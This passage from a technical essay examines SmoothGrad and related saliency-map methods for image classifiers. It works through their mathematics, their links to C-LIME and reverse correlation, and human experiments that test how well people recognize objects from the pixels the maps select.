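|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 1 | about 0 |
| Absolute SmoothGrad | about 2.02 | about 1.91 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | about 5.5 | about 4.5 |
| VarGrad | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |

SmoothGrad separates the pixels completely. Absolute SmoothGrad gives the first pixel a value only 6 percent higher, although that pixel can change the score by 1 and the other can hardly change it. VarGrad gives both pixels the same value, because adding a constant to every derivative doesn't change their variance.

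These are averages over all possible noise. With 50 copies, the standard error of SmoothGrad for the first pixel is about 0.30. Reducing it to 0.033, the size of the ripple left after smoothing, would take roughly 4,000 copies. At the usual settings, the ripple therefore adds very little to the error in this example, most of which comes from using too few copies.

### What absolute and squared maps measure

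Taking absolute values before averaging makes a difference only when the derivative changes sign. If the ripple in the derivative had an amplitude of 0.5 instead of 3, the derivative would always lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and SmoothGrad and Absolute SmoothGrad would both give about 1. They differ when the fluctuations are larger than the trend, and Absolute SmoothGrad then depends mostly on the size of the fluctuations. Sarpong and Commey point out that Absolute SmoothGrad is not the gradient of any smoothed model, so the identity can't be used to justify it. This matters in practice because Captum's default settings produce absolute maps.

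An absolute map could still outline an object clearly. Suppose no pixel in a photograph has any trend, but the derivatives swing by 3 in the background and by 6 on a dog. SmoothGrad's values would be close to zero everywhere, while Absolute SmoothGrad's would be about 1.9 in the background and 3.8 on the dog.

The gradient can be expected to vary more between noisy copies on the object than elsewhere. Units that detect a dog's features are more likely to be near their switching point where there is a dog, and they should carry large weights toward the score for "dog". If noise turns on a unit with weight w in half of the copies, the unit contributes w to the derivative in those copies and 0 in the rest. Its contribution has mean w/2 and variance w²/4, which both grow with the weight. This is a conjecture about trained networks, but it would explain how absolute, squared and variance maps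 can all highlight objects.

Signed averages can also miss pixels that matter. For example, a pixel's score might be 1 − 4(x − 0.5)², which is 1 at mid-gray and 0 at both black and white. At mid-gray, brightening and darkening the pixel lower the score equally, so the positive and negative derivatives cancel and SmoothGrad gives zero. With σ = 0.1, Absolute SmoothGrad gives about 0.64. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) point out in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that averaging signed gradients over symmetric noise captures only the antisymmetric part of the score around the image, which is the part that changes in opposite directions when the pixel gets brighter and darker. They recommend squared gradients for this reason. Squaring detects the mid-gray pixel, but it also gives a high value to a pixel with only a ripple, as the table shows.

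### Does SmoothGrad really smooth the gradient?

Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth". They expand the average as a Taylor series, which in one dimension gives

f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

The terms with odd powers of the noise drop out because positive and negative draws are equally likely. This leaves the plain saliency map plus corrections from higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues looked for a term representing smoothing but found none.

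The expansion is correct for well-behaved functions, but only the whole series represents smoothing. In the worked example at x = 0, the plain derivative is 4. The first correction, −13.5, brings the total to −9.5, and the second, 30.4, brings it to 20.9. The total keeps swinging back and forth until it settles, after about 15 corrections, at 1.03, the value we get from the smoothed score. Stopping after one or two corrections would wrongly suggest that noise makes the gradient more extreme.

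The series also describes a ReLU network poorly, because the network is made of flat pieces and its second and higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The formula would then imply that SmoothGrad never changes a saliency map, which is false. The smoothed-score identity avoids this problem because it doesn't use higher derivatives. Wang and colleagues also prove that smoothing limits how fast the gradient can vary. If the score never exceeds F in absolute value, the smoothed gradients of two images can differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the images, so doubling the noise level cuts the limit to a quarter. The claim by Seo and colleagues is true of the original network's gradient, which stays as rough as before, but not of the average that SmoothGrad estimates.

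They also state that VarGrad "is independent of the gradient of the score function". This is true of their formula, as the two pixels with equal VarGrad values illustrate. But VarGrad can still be related to the gradient across the pixels of a real image. In the example of a switching unit with weight w, a larger weight raises both the average derivative and its variance.

### The slope of a fitted line

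SmoothGrad can also be interpreted without gradients. LIME, another explanation method, makes altered copies of an input, records the model's score for each and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those scores. The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version of LIME for continuous inputs, called C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear regression. They proved that if C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same noise, they have the same expected result. For pixel i it is

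cov(aᵢ, S(a)) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy, aᵢ is its value at pixel i and cov is the covariance. If the score tends to be higher in copies where the noise made the pixel brighter, the pixel gets a positive value. (Vision scientists use the same kind of formula in reverse correlation, a method for finding out which parts of noisy images influence people's answers.)

SmoothGrad's value for a pixel is therefore the slope of the line that best fits the scores of noisy copies. In the worked example, the scores of copies around x = 0 lie close to a line of slope 1.03, and the ripple barely changes that slope. The mid-gray pixel gets a value of zero because the best-fitting line at a symmetrical peak is flat.

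The equivalence doesn't extend to LIME as people normally use it on photographs. Standard LIME hides parts of the image with masks, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and favors explanations with few nonzero coefficients. C-LIME does none of these things. The theorem also doesn't cover absolute or squared gradients.

C-LIME would also be impractical for full-size images. A regression with 150,528 coefficients and an intercept needs at least 150,529 noisy copies to have a unique solution, whereas one backward pass gives every pixel's derivative. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of inputs itself for C-LIME. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments, which used synthetic data and data from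 fields such as finance and online shopping.

### Which fluctuations survive

The worked example has only one ripple, but a real score fluctuates at many scales. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat these fluctuations as a spectrum of frequencies. The frequencies describe how the score changes as a pixel gets brighter or darker, not patterns across the image such as stripes or edges.

Taking a derivative multiplies the amplitude of each ripple by its frequency k, which is why a ripple of 0.01 in the score became a swing of 3 in the gradient. Averaging over noise multiplies the amplitude by exp(−k²σ²/2), which reduces high frequencies most. Together, these act as a band-pass filter that weakens very slow and very fast ripples and favors those with a frequency near 1/σ. The next table applies this to three ripples that each change the score by up to 0.01.

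| Frequency k | Swing in plain gradient | With σ = 0.001 | With σ = 0.01 | With σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |

The fastest ripple dominates the plain gradient, although all three have the same effect on the score. At each noise level, a different ripple has the largest swing. If the three ripples belonged to three pixels, changing σ could reverse the pixels' ranking in the map without any change to the network. Averaging doesn't change the gradient of a straight-line trend at any noise level.

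Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a map made at one noise level shows only one band of frequencies and can mislead. They also give a formula for squared gradients, in which more noise suppresses fast ripples in the same way. That formula fails for the worked example because squaring removes the signs before anything can cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared gives the pure ripple a value of about 4.5 at both σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. The band-pass description is therefore reliable for signed averages but not for squared ones.

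This analysis doesn't explain why removing ripples along a pixel's brightness makes the map look less grainy across the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the two are connected because neighboring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. When they do, sharp transitions in the score appear in the gradient as variation from one pixel to the next. They tested this by training otherwise identical networks with smoother or sharper versions of ReLU. On all four versions of their image datasets, smoother units produced less grainy saliency maps without any added noise.

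The result suggests that much of the speckle comes from the network's own sharp transitions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the speckle reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. Both could be true, because a sharp transition can be a real property of the network and still have almost no effect on the score, as with the ripple in the worked example. When Woerl and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative in one architecture, its maps still varied about as much between training runs.

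How much SmoothGrad changes a map depends heavily on the architecture. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measured the graininess of maps for 1,000 images by their average spatial frequency. SmoothGrad reduced this average from 0.390 to 0.286 (27 percent) in a small convolutional network with ReLU units, and from 0.263 to 0.247 (6 percent) in ResNet50, a standard residual network. In ViT-B16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, the average fell only from 0.222 to 0.221.

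## Why might smoothed maps match the features people use?

Al-Ghetaa found that, of the methods compared with human performance, saliency with noise tunneling agreed with it best, and suggested that it may "better approximate the nuanced visual cues" people use. Al-Ghetaa doesn't explain how averaging over noise would do this. The thesis's only speculation about causes is that the many layers of VGG-16, the network whose maps matched people most closely, may resemble the hierarchy of visual areas in the brain. That could explain why VGG-16 did better than other networks, but not why noise tunneling did better than other methods, because every method ran on the same set of networks.

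Several mechanisms could explain a match. Some would mean that smoothed maps reveal features shared by networks and people, while others would produce a match even if networks and people recognized objects quite differently.

### Structure that survives noise

Independent noise on each pixel disturbs small features more than large ones. Suppose one unit in a network adds up the pixels in a 4-pixel patch, another adds up a 400-pixel patch, and every pixel in both patches is brighter than its surroundings by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The signals are 0.4 and 40. Random errors partly cancel, so at a noise level of 15 percent, the noise in the two sums has a standard deviation of only 0.3 and 3. If each unit switches on at half its normal signal, noise switches off the small-patch unit in about a quarter of the copies but almost never switches off the large-patch unit. The small-patch unit also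 switches on in about a quarter of the copies when there is no patch.

SmoothGrad weights each path through the network by the share of noisy copies in which it is active, so it should emphasize large, stable features over fine detail. People can recognize objects in dim light and grainy photographs, which suggests that they rely on stable features too. But a field of grass or snow is also large and stable, so this doesn't explain why a smoothed map would highlight the object more than its background.

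Research on robust classifiers, whose answers stay the same when someone slightly alters an image, offers some evidence. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomized smoothing, a defense that replaces a classifier's output with its average over noisy copies of the input. They repeatedly changed a photograph's pixels in whatever direction raised the score for a different category. Recognizable features of the new category appeared when they used a smoothed network, whereas an ordinary network mostly made the photograph grainier. Gradients that produce such recognizable features are called perceptually aligned. At each step, they estimated the gradient by averaging the signed gradients of the class score over 20 noisy copies, which is the SmoothGrad formula.

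They also varied the noise. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the procedure tended to produce a single coherent object, and with 0.25 it scattered features of the object around the picture. We would expect this if stronger noise favors larger structures. However, on their pixel scale from 0 to 1, these settings are 100 and 25 percent of the range, above the 10 to 20 percent usual for saliency maps.

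A more important difference from noise tunneling is that the experiment compared a smoothed classifier, whose network was trained on noisy images, with an ordinary network without smoothing. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that training with noise makes saliency maps cleaner even without smoothing, so some of the improvement may come from the training. Kaur and colleagues also judged the pictures by eye, and each picture took many gradient steps to produce, whereas a saliency map shows only one gradient.

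Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation for these results. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and researchers often picture them as a curved surface, the image manifold, within that larger space. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, perhaps with the dog's head turned slightly, while a step off it adds something like static. Srinivas and colleagues argue that gradients become perceptually aligned when a model is less sensitive to steps off the manifold than to steps along it.

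For very small noise, robustness to off-manifold noise is provably equivalent to having a gradient that points along the manifold. The score's response to a tiny change depends only on the gradient, so its response to off-manifold noise depends only on the gradient's off-manifold part. If the gradient has a length of 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, off-manifold noise accounts for 16/25, or 64 percent, of the average squared change in the score. Reducing the off-manifold part from 4 to 1 lowers that share to 10 percent.

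To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues used several methods, including randomized smoothing, to train networks with increasing robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive off the manifold, with little change along it, and their gradients became more perceptually aligned. With still more robustness, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply and alignment declined. If noise tunneling behaves similarly, its maps should align best with human perception at an intermediate noise level.

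Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the direction in which a photograph would have to change to become more typical of its category. They obtained that direction from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and made the comparison using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed by another neural network. No people took part in these measurements, despite the word "perceptual". Srinivas and colleagues count SmoothGrad's clean maps as an instance of the same phenomenon, but the networks they tested had been trained to be robust. The results may not carry over to an ordinary network that receives noisy images only when someone computes its saliency map.

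Their theory addresses the problem of the background. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the category, and a distractor, which carries none, and prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. When they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But they point out that a dataset with many diverse categories may have no distractor, because the background also helps to identify the category, as sky does for an airplane. Even the best possible classifier's gradient could then cover the sky, whether or not people pay attention to it.

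### Directions in which natural images vary

The manifold may also explain the effect of smoothing more directly. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an attribution map is more structured and explanatory the closer it lies to the tangent space, the set of all directions along the manifold at a given image. The researchers estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them. They then divided the length of the part of each map that lies in the tangent space by the length of the whole map. The result is 1 for a map entirely within the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it.

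A random map scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of dimensions of the manifold and d is the number of pixel values. For the 32-by-32-pixel digits, k is 10 and d is 1,024, which gives a score of about 0.1. Nearly all random variation therefore points off the manifold, so averaging it away should raise the score. Suppose a gradient has a steady part of length 1 in the tangent space and a random part of length 3 that differs for every noisy copy. A single gradient scores about 0.33, and averaging 50 gradients raises the score to about 0.92.

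The real results were much less impressive. On the digits, the plain gradient averaged 0.31, and SmoothGrad scored at most 0.40, which was Input × Gradient's score and the highest of the four methods that Bordt and colleagues tested. They write in one passage that SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient on every dataset, but in another they exclude these digits. Either way, most of the off-manifold part of the gradient must have persisted across the noisy copies, contrary to the assumption in the example above.

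SmoothGrad did better on larger images. It scored highest of the four methods on 128-by-128-pixel handwritten characters, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. It also beat the plain gradient on digits when Bordt and colleagues enlarged them to 256 by 256 pixels, which suggests that its advantage depends on the number of pixels. It may therefore do well on the 224-by-224-pixel photographs common in vision research, but the study's only everyday photographs came from CIFAR-10, where Input × Gradient scored highest.

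They also ran a user study with 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning. None of the three tasks involved recognizing anything from a masked image.

| Comparison | Question | Choices for the first | Choices for the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient or plain gradient, small photographs | Which better highlights the object? | 217 | 36 | 47 |
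| Tangent part or off-manifold part of the same map, digits | Which is more structured? | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| Map with the higher or lower tangent score, digits | Which is more structured? | 315 | 143 | 142 |

The preferences are clear, but they provide little evidence about SmoothGrad. The task with photographs tested Input × Gradient, which can copy edges from the photograph into the map. In the tasks with digits, the instructions illustrated "structured" by contrasting a letter with randomly placed dots. The students were judging how orderly the maps looked, not whether the maps marked features people use to recognize a digit.

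A map can also lie close to the tangent space without being faithful to the classifier. Bordt and colleagues note that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier. They regard alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. An accurate network doesn't guarantee alignment either. They construct a classification problem that a network solves without errors, even though its gradient is perpendicular to the tangent space for about half of the images.

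The noisy copies used in noise tunneling are also far from the manifold of natural images. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, 15 percent noise moves the image a distance of about 58 (0.15 × √150,528). Kaur and colleagues needed a distance of only 40 to make a photograph resemble a different category. Sarpong and Commey list off-manifold perturbations as a common cause of failure in attribution methods, since a model's behavior on unnatural inputs may be a poor guide to its behavior on natural ones. SmoothGrad might bring the gradient closer to the manifold, but it does so by measuring the network's response to images unlike its training data.

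### Classification images

Reverse correlation, the method mentioned earlier, provides another possible link between SmoothGrad and human vision, this one mathematical. In one version, a person sees the same image many times with different random noise and reports each time whether some target is present. The researcher then works out which pixels tended to be brighter or darker when the person said yes. The resulting map is called a classification image. Al-Ghetaa traces the technique to a 1996 study by Albert Ahumada of how precisely people can judge the alignment of two lines.

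SmoothGrad estimates nearly the same quantity, although it is usually computed in a different way. The smoothed score is an average of the score S over images a near the original image x, weighted by a bell curve p centered on x. With a single pixel, this is

S_σ(x) = ∫ S(a) p(a − x) da.

Changing x moves the bell curve but leaves S as it was, so to differentiate the smoothed score we only need the derivative of the curve. For a normal distribution, the derivative of p(a − x) with respect to x is p(a − x) × (a − x)/σ². The difference a − x is the noise ε. With many pixels, the same calculation gives

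∂S_σ(x)/∂xᵢ = (average over ε of S(x + ε) × εᵢ) / σ².

SmoothGrad's expected value for a pixel is the average of the noisy image's score times the noise added to that pixel, divided by the noise variance σ². Because the noise averages zero, this equals the covariance formula that Agarwal and colleagues derived for C-LIME. For example, if the score is 4x, the product averages 4σ², and dividing by σ² gives 4, the correct derivative.

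The right-hand side contains no derivative of S. It requires only the noise that was added and the response that followed, so the formula also works for a system that nobody can differentiate, such as a person. Let the response be 1 when a person says "dog" and 0 otherwise, and let P be the share of trials on which the person says "dog". The formula then becomes

P(1 − P)/σ² × (average noise on "dog" trials − average noise on other trials).

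The difference in parentheses is a basic classification image. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose σ is 0.1, the person says "dog" half the time, and the noise at one pixel averages 0.02 on "dog" trials and −0.02 on the others. The result is 25 × 0.04, or 1, so brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the probability of "dog" by about one percentage point.

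SmoothGrad, unlike plain saliency, therefore has a counterpart that researchers can measure in people. A network and a person could react completely differently to tiny changes but still respond similarly on average over a range of noise. If so, their smoothed maps would match even if the network's plain map looked nothing like the person's classification image. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result.

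The correspondence is also imperfect. Saliency maps normally use the score for one category, but when people choose between two categories, their answers depend on the evidence for both. The smoothed gradient of the difference between the two class scores would be a closer counterpart. The noise levels should match as well, since changing σ can change which pixels rank highest. Most importantly, the thesis and Muzellec and colleagues tested how well people recognize objects in masked photographs. A pixel that shifts people's answers slightly when noise changes its brightness may not be one they need to recognize the object.

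Muzellec and colleagues describe classification images as slow, noisy and hard to compare with the outputs of networks. The formula shows that the comparison is in principle easier than it seems, but the method is certainly slow. An ideal observer who never makes a random error and whose answers depend equally on 5,000 pixels would need about 31,000 trials with a single photograph before each of those pixels had an expected value twice its standard error. Al-Ghetaa also warns that the noise left over after averaging can make irrelevant regions look important. For a network, backpropagation makes most of these trials unnecessary.

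The argument fails for Absolute SmoothGrad because correlating responses with noise recovers the average of the signed derivatives, and two systems with the same average can have absolute derivatives of very different sizes. In the earlier worked example, SmoothGrad gives the pixel with a ripple but no trend a value of about 0, while Absolute SmoothGrad gives it 1.91. If a person's answers depended on that pixel in the same way, the classification image would be almost blank there.

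Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't cause this problem, because we can do the same to a classification image. But if the maps in the human studies came from Captum's defaults, which take absolute values before averaging, their agreement with human performance needs another explanation. The same applies to SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

### Explanations that don't involve shared features

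Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle of the frame, so a map that was always brightest in the middle would mark the object in many photographs without any information from a classifier. Convolutional networks may tend slightly toward such maps. A three-by-three filter that moves across an image one pixel at a time, with one pixel of padding around the border, covers an interior pixel in nine positions but a corner pixel in only four, so corner pixels have fewer paths to the output. This tendency would affect plain saliency maps too, so it could explain an advantage for smoothed maps only if smoothing strengthened it. Comparing both kinds of map with a fixed central disk would show whether it does.

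Muzellec and colleagues provide some evidence that a map has to do more than outline the object to reproduce the pattern of human errors. They showed people 40 photographs with the background removed. Average accuracy was 0.93, but image-level consistency was only 0.38, meaning that people's accuracy on each cut-out object only weakly predicted their accuracy on the original photograph. Bubbles, a method that reveals parts of an image at random to find those that help people recognize it, produced masked images with a consistency of 0.56 at one setting. However, accuracy on the cut-out objects was so close to its maximum that it varied little between images, leaving little to correlate with accuracy on the originals. This may explain part of the low consistency.

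Edges could produce a match in a similar way. The outline of a dog helps people recognize it, and an edge detector can find that outline without being trained to recognize dogs. Smoothing may also favor strong edges because, as discussed above, noise of 0.15 hides faint texture but not a brightness jump of 0.5. A smoothed map could then contain features that matter to people, but mainly because the photograph has high contrast there. The match would tell us something about the classifier only if the smoothed map agreed with people better than an edge map of the same photograph does.

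People may also mistake a smooth map for a correct one. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 people to assess maps from different networks, and found that they considered smoother maps more sufficient and trustworthy. The smoothing came from a blur filter inside the network and training on adversarial examples, not from noise tunneling. A method can produce more trusted maps while making the network less accurate. On ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished categories, accuracy was 96.3 percent for the ordinary network and 66.6 percent for the one with the filter and adversarial training. Bhusal and colleagues checked faithfulness separately and report that the filter did not reduce it.

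A preference for tidy maps could explain why researchers and users like SmoothGrad, but it can't directly explain the results of the thesis or of Muzellec and colleagues. Their participants saw a masked photograph for a tenth of a second and chose between two objects, without rating any maps.

Tidiness could still help in that task, because pixels are easier to interpret when they are next to each other. Keeping 5 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph leaves about 2,500 pixels. A round patch of that many pixels would be 57 pixels across and might show a dog's entire face, while the same number scattered at random would be mostly isolated dots. The patch would be much easier to recognize even if the network relied equally on both sets of pixels. Smoothed maps could therefore beat plain ones just because their top-ranked pixels are more clustered. To test this, researchers could blur the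 plain saliency map until its top pixels were as clustered as the smoothed map's, then show people photographs masked with each map. If people did equally well with both, clustering would be enough to explain the smoothed map's advantage.

The gray area around the visible pixels might also give away the answer, since a compact region shaped like an elephant is a clue whatever it contains. To check for this, Al-Ghetaa repeated the tests between two networks, replacing the plain gray with a phase-scrambled background that has no recognizable objects. The results were broadly the same. Cost prevented a repeat of the human experiment, so the effect of silhouettes on people remains unknown.

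## What happens when people see only the pixels the map selects?

If an attribution map marks the visual cues people use, they should be able to recognize an object from the map's highest-ranked pixels alone. Al-Ghetaa tested this, as did Muzellec and colleagues, and in the later study people recognized most objects from as little as 5 percent of the pixels. But neither study establishes that smoothing the map helped people recognize the objects. Al-Ghetaa picked the best of 70 combinations of network and method, and Muzellec and colleagues never showed people the pixels that plain saliency selects.

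### Bubbles

Vision scientists have long used random masks to find out which parts of an image people need. In the Bubbles method, introduced by Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns in 2001, the researcher covers a photograph with gray except for small round windows at random positions, then asks a person to identify the object. After many trials with different windows, the researcher gives high values to the parts that were visible more often when people answered correctly.

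Muzellec and colleagues used Bubbles as a benchmark. For each photograph, they made 50 random masks with 20 windows each. A window is fully clear at its center and fades out along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Pixels are more visible where windows overlap, so a pixel that two windows would each show at half strength appears at 75 percent. They gave more weight to masks that led to above-average accuracy, added the masks together, blurred the sum and kept its top-ranked pixels. They then tested how well people recognized the objects from those pixels alone.

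The Bubbles maps for 40 photographs took an estimated 36,000 trials. A network can produce its maps without human trials, and checking the result takes about 4,000 on the original photographs. If these maps worked as well as Bubbles, they would save a great deal of effort.

Bubbles is an imperfect standard, however. Al-Ghetaa, citing a 2004 critique by Richard Murray and Jason Gold, warns that it can miss features that people use in combination. Suppose people recognize a face only when they see both eyes, and each eye is independently visible on 20 percent of the masks. Both eyes would then be visible on only 4 percent, or 2 masks out of 50, so their value in the final map would depend heavily on luck. A network's map could therefore beat Bubbles without accurately showing which cues people use.

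### Explanation-masked images

An explanation-masked image is a photograph in which the pixels an attribution map ranks highest keep their original colors and the rest are gray.

Al-Ghetaa turned to these images because comparing maps directly worked poorly. Maps from two methods could highlight the same areas and still be far apart numerically, partly because the methods use different scales. The thesis measures this problem with a score called sharpness, the share of photographs for which two methods' maps of the same photograph are closer together than maps of different photographs are on average. Sharpness averaged 0.68 for the raw maps and 0.99 for masked images that kept half the pixels. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because two masked versions of one photograph contain pixels from the same scene, so they would tend to resemble each other even if the methods disagreed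 about which pixels matter.

A mask can also hide the top-ranked pixels, which tests whether they are necessary for recognition rather than sufficient. Al-Ghetaa made both kinds of mask for the tests between networks but showed people only the kind that keeps the top pixels, and Muzellec and colleagues did the same. People might be able to identify a zebra from either its flank or its head, so they would pass a test with only one of them visible, and their success would not reveal which part they normally use. Muzellec and colleagues describe their masks as a test of both sufficiency and necessity, but the human experiment tests only sufficiency.

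### The thesis experiment

Al-Ghetaa made masks with seven networks and ten attribution methods: plain saliency, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, Occlusion, Deconvolution, Feature Ablation (which removes features and records the change in the output) and Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over several baselines). Each of the 70 combinations produced masks for the same 50 photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The photographs showed ten types of object, such as bears, cars and chairs. The masks kept the top 15 percent of the pixels, a cutoff Al-Ghetaa chose by looking at the masked photographs and judging which ones preserved enough context.

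One hundred people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On each trial they saw a masked photograph for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects. They completed about 350 trials each, or 35,000 in total. For each combination, Al-Ghetaa computed the correlation between people's performance and the network's on the same masked images, across the 50 photographs. VGG-16 with noise-tunneled saliency had the highest correlation, 0.45.

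The 35,000 trials covered 3,500 masked images, so each image received about ten answers. If people recognize an image 85 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With ten answers, an image's measured accuracy can take only eleven values, so many of the 50 photographs must tie.

Such random errors make it risky to pick a winner from 70 combinations. Treating the photographs as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.20 to 0.65. If all 70 combinations had the same true correlation of 0.15 and their errors were independent, the highest measured correlation would average about 0.46, almost exactly the observed value. The errors are not independent, because every combination used the same photographs, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the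 agreement, since 70 independent combinations with no true correlation would produce a value of 0.45 or higher only about 4 percent of the time. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that at least one combination agrees with people to some extent, but much weaker evidence that noise-tunneled saliency is the best method. Choosing the winner on half of the photographs and measuring its correlation on the other half would have removed the bias.

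Plain saliency was one of the ten methods, so it must have scored lower than noise-tunneled saliency with VGG-16. The thesis doesn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

The correlation is also an indirect measure of shared cues. A small, dark bird may be hard for people and networks to recognize under any mask, and such photographs raise the correlation whichever pixels the map selects. A mask that completely hides a dog also raises the correlation, because people and the network will both do badly on that photograph.

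Al-Ghetaa writes that the best combination approached the noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the randomness in people's answers. Al-Ghetaa estimates this ceiling by splitting the answers into random halves and correlating them. This estimate is too low because each half contains fewer answers than the full data. For example, if the halves have a correlation of 0.5, the standard Spearman–Brown correction gives the full data a reliability of 0.67. A perfect model could reach a correlation of √0.67, or about 0.82, so there may be much more room for improvement than the thesis suggests.

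*Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024), a conference version of the work, reports the same correlation of 0.45 but describes masks from six networks and a pool of 300 participants. Because these numbers differ between the two versions, it is hard to know exactly how many answers the result is based on.

### Ranking the methods with networks

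Muzellec and colleagues ranked 12 attribution methods using networks alone, then tested only the best and worst on people, so that human data would not determine the winner. They used 11 networks, from older ones such as AlexNet to vision transformers. All had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the team retrained only the last layer, on 1,400 photographs of ten object types. They set aside another 200 photographs for testing, 40 for people and 160 to compare networks.

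1. For each network, find a partner that finds the same photographs easy or hard. The best partner for ResNet-50 was VGG19, and the correlation between their accuracies was 0.74.
2. For each attribution method, compute maps from both networks and measure how far apart they are. The similarity score is one divided by this distance.
3. Mask the photographs with the partner's maps, keeping between 1 and 50 percent of the pixels, and run both networks on the results.
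4. Correlate the two networks' accuracies across the masked photographs.
5. Check whether the methods that gave more similar maps in step 2 also gave higher correlations in step 4.

The last step matters because nobody can compute a person's saliency map. If agreement on masked photographs correlates with agreement between maps, researchers can use people's answers in place of their maps. For ResNet-50, the ranking of methods by accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the ranking by map similarity, and Muzellec and colleagues report that the approach worked for most networks.

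That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest correlation across 12 cutoffs. If two rankings of 12 methods were unrelated and the cutoffs gave independent results, the highest of the 12 correlations would still average about 0.49. The inflation here should be smaller because neighboring cutoffs keep mostly the same pixels.

Two networks can have similar maps without either map being accurate, although Muzellec and colleagues call the map similarities the "ground truth". Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature salience* that a feature's prominence, rather than the information it carries about the category, drives the importance that attribution methods give it. If so, two networks' maps might agree simply because both highlight the most prominent parts of a photograph.

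The final ranking orders the methods by their correlations from step 4, averaged over all pairs of networks. Noise-tunneled saliency came first with 0.73 and Deconvolution last with 0.66. Three methods appear both with and without noise tunneling, which allows a direct comparison.

| Method | Rank without noise tunneling | Rank with noise tunneling |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 7 | 1 |
| Input × Gradient | 2 | 4 |
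| Deconvolution | 12 | 11 |

Noise tunneling increased agreement between networks for saliency, made little difference for Deconvolution and reduced agreement for Input × Gradient. Input × Gradient may respond differently because it multiplies each noisy copy's gradient by that copy's pixel values, so the noise affects both parts of the product.

The improvement for saliency is also small in absolute terms. Plain saliency ranked between the best and worst methods, so its correlation was between 0.66 and 0.73, and smoothing added at most 0.07. For comparison, a single correlation of 0.7 measured on the 80 photographs in each test split has a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging over many pairs of networks makes the ranking more precise than this, but all the pairs share the same 160 photographs.

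The ranking may partly measure how little each mask disturbs the networks. ResNet-50 and VGG19 already had a correlation of 0.74 on the original photographs. A mask that left both networks' answers almost unchanged would preserve that agreement, whether or not it kept the pixels people need. Networks also may not predict well how people cope with missing pixels. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) compared people with networks on partly covered photographs. Most networks trained only on images became much less accurate, while models trained on both images and language outperformed people on heavily covered photographs.

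### The human test

Muzellec and colleagues used maps from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, for the human test because its accuracy across the original photographs was closest to people's. They masked the 40 reserved photographs using ConvNeXt's noise-tunneled saliency maps and, for comparison, its Deconvolution maps. Fifty-six people saw the masked photographs with six different percentages of pixels visible. As in the thesis, each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and then the person chose between two objects.

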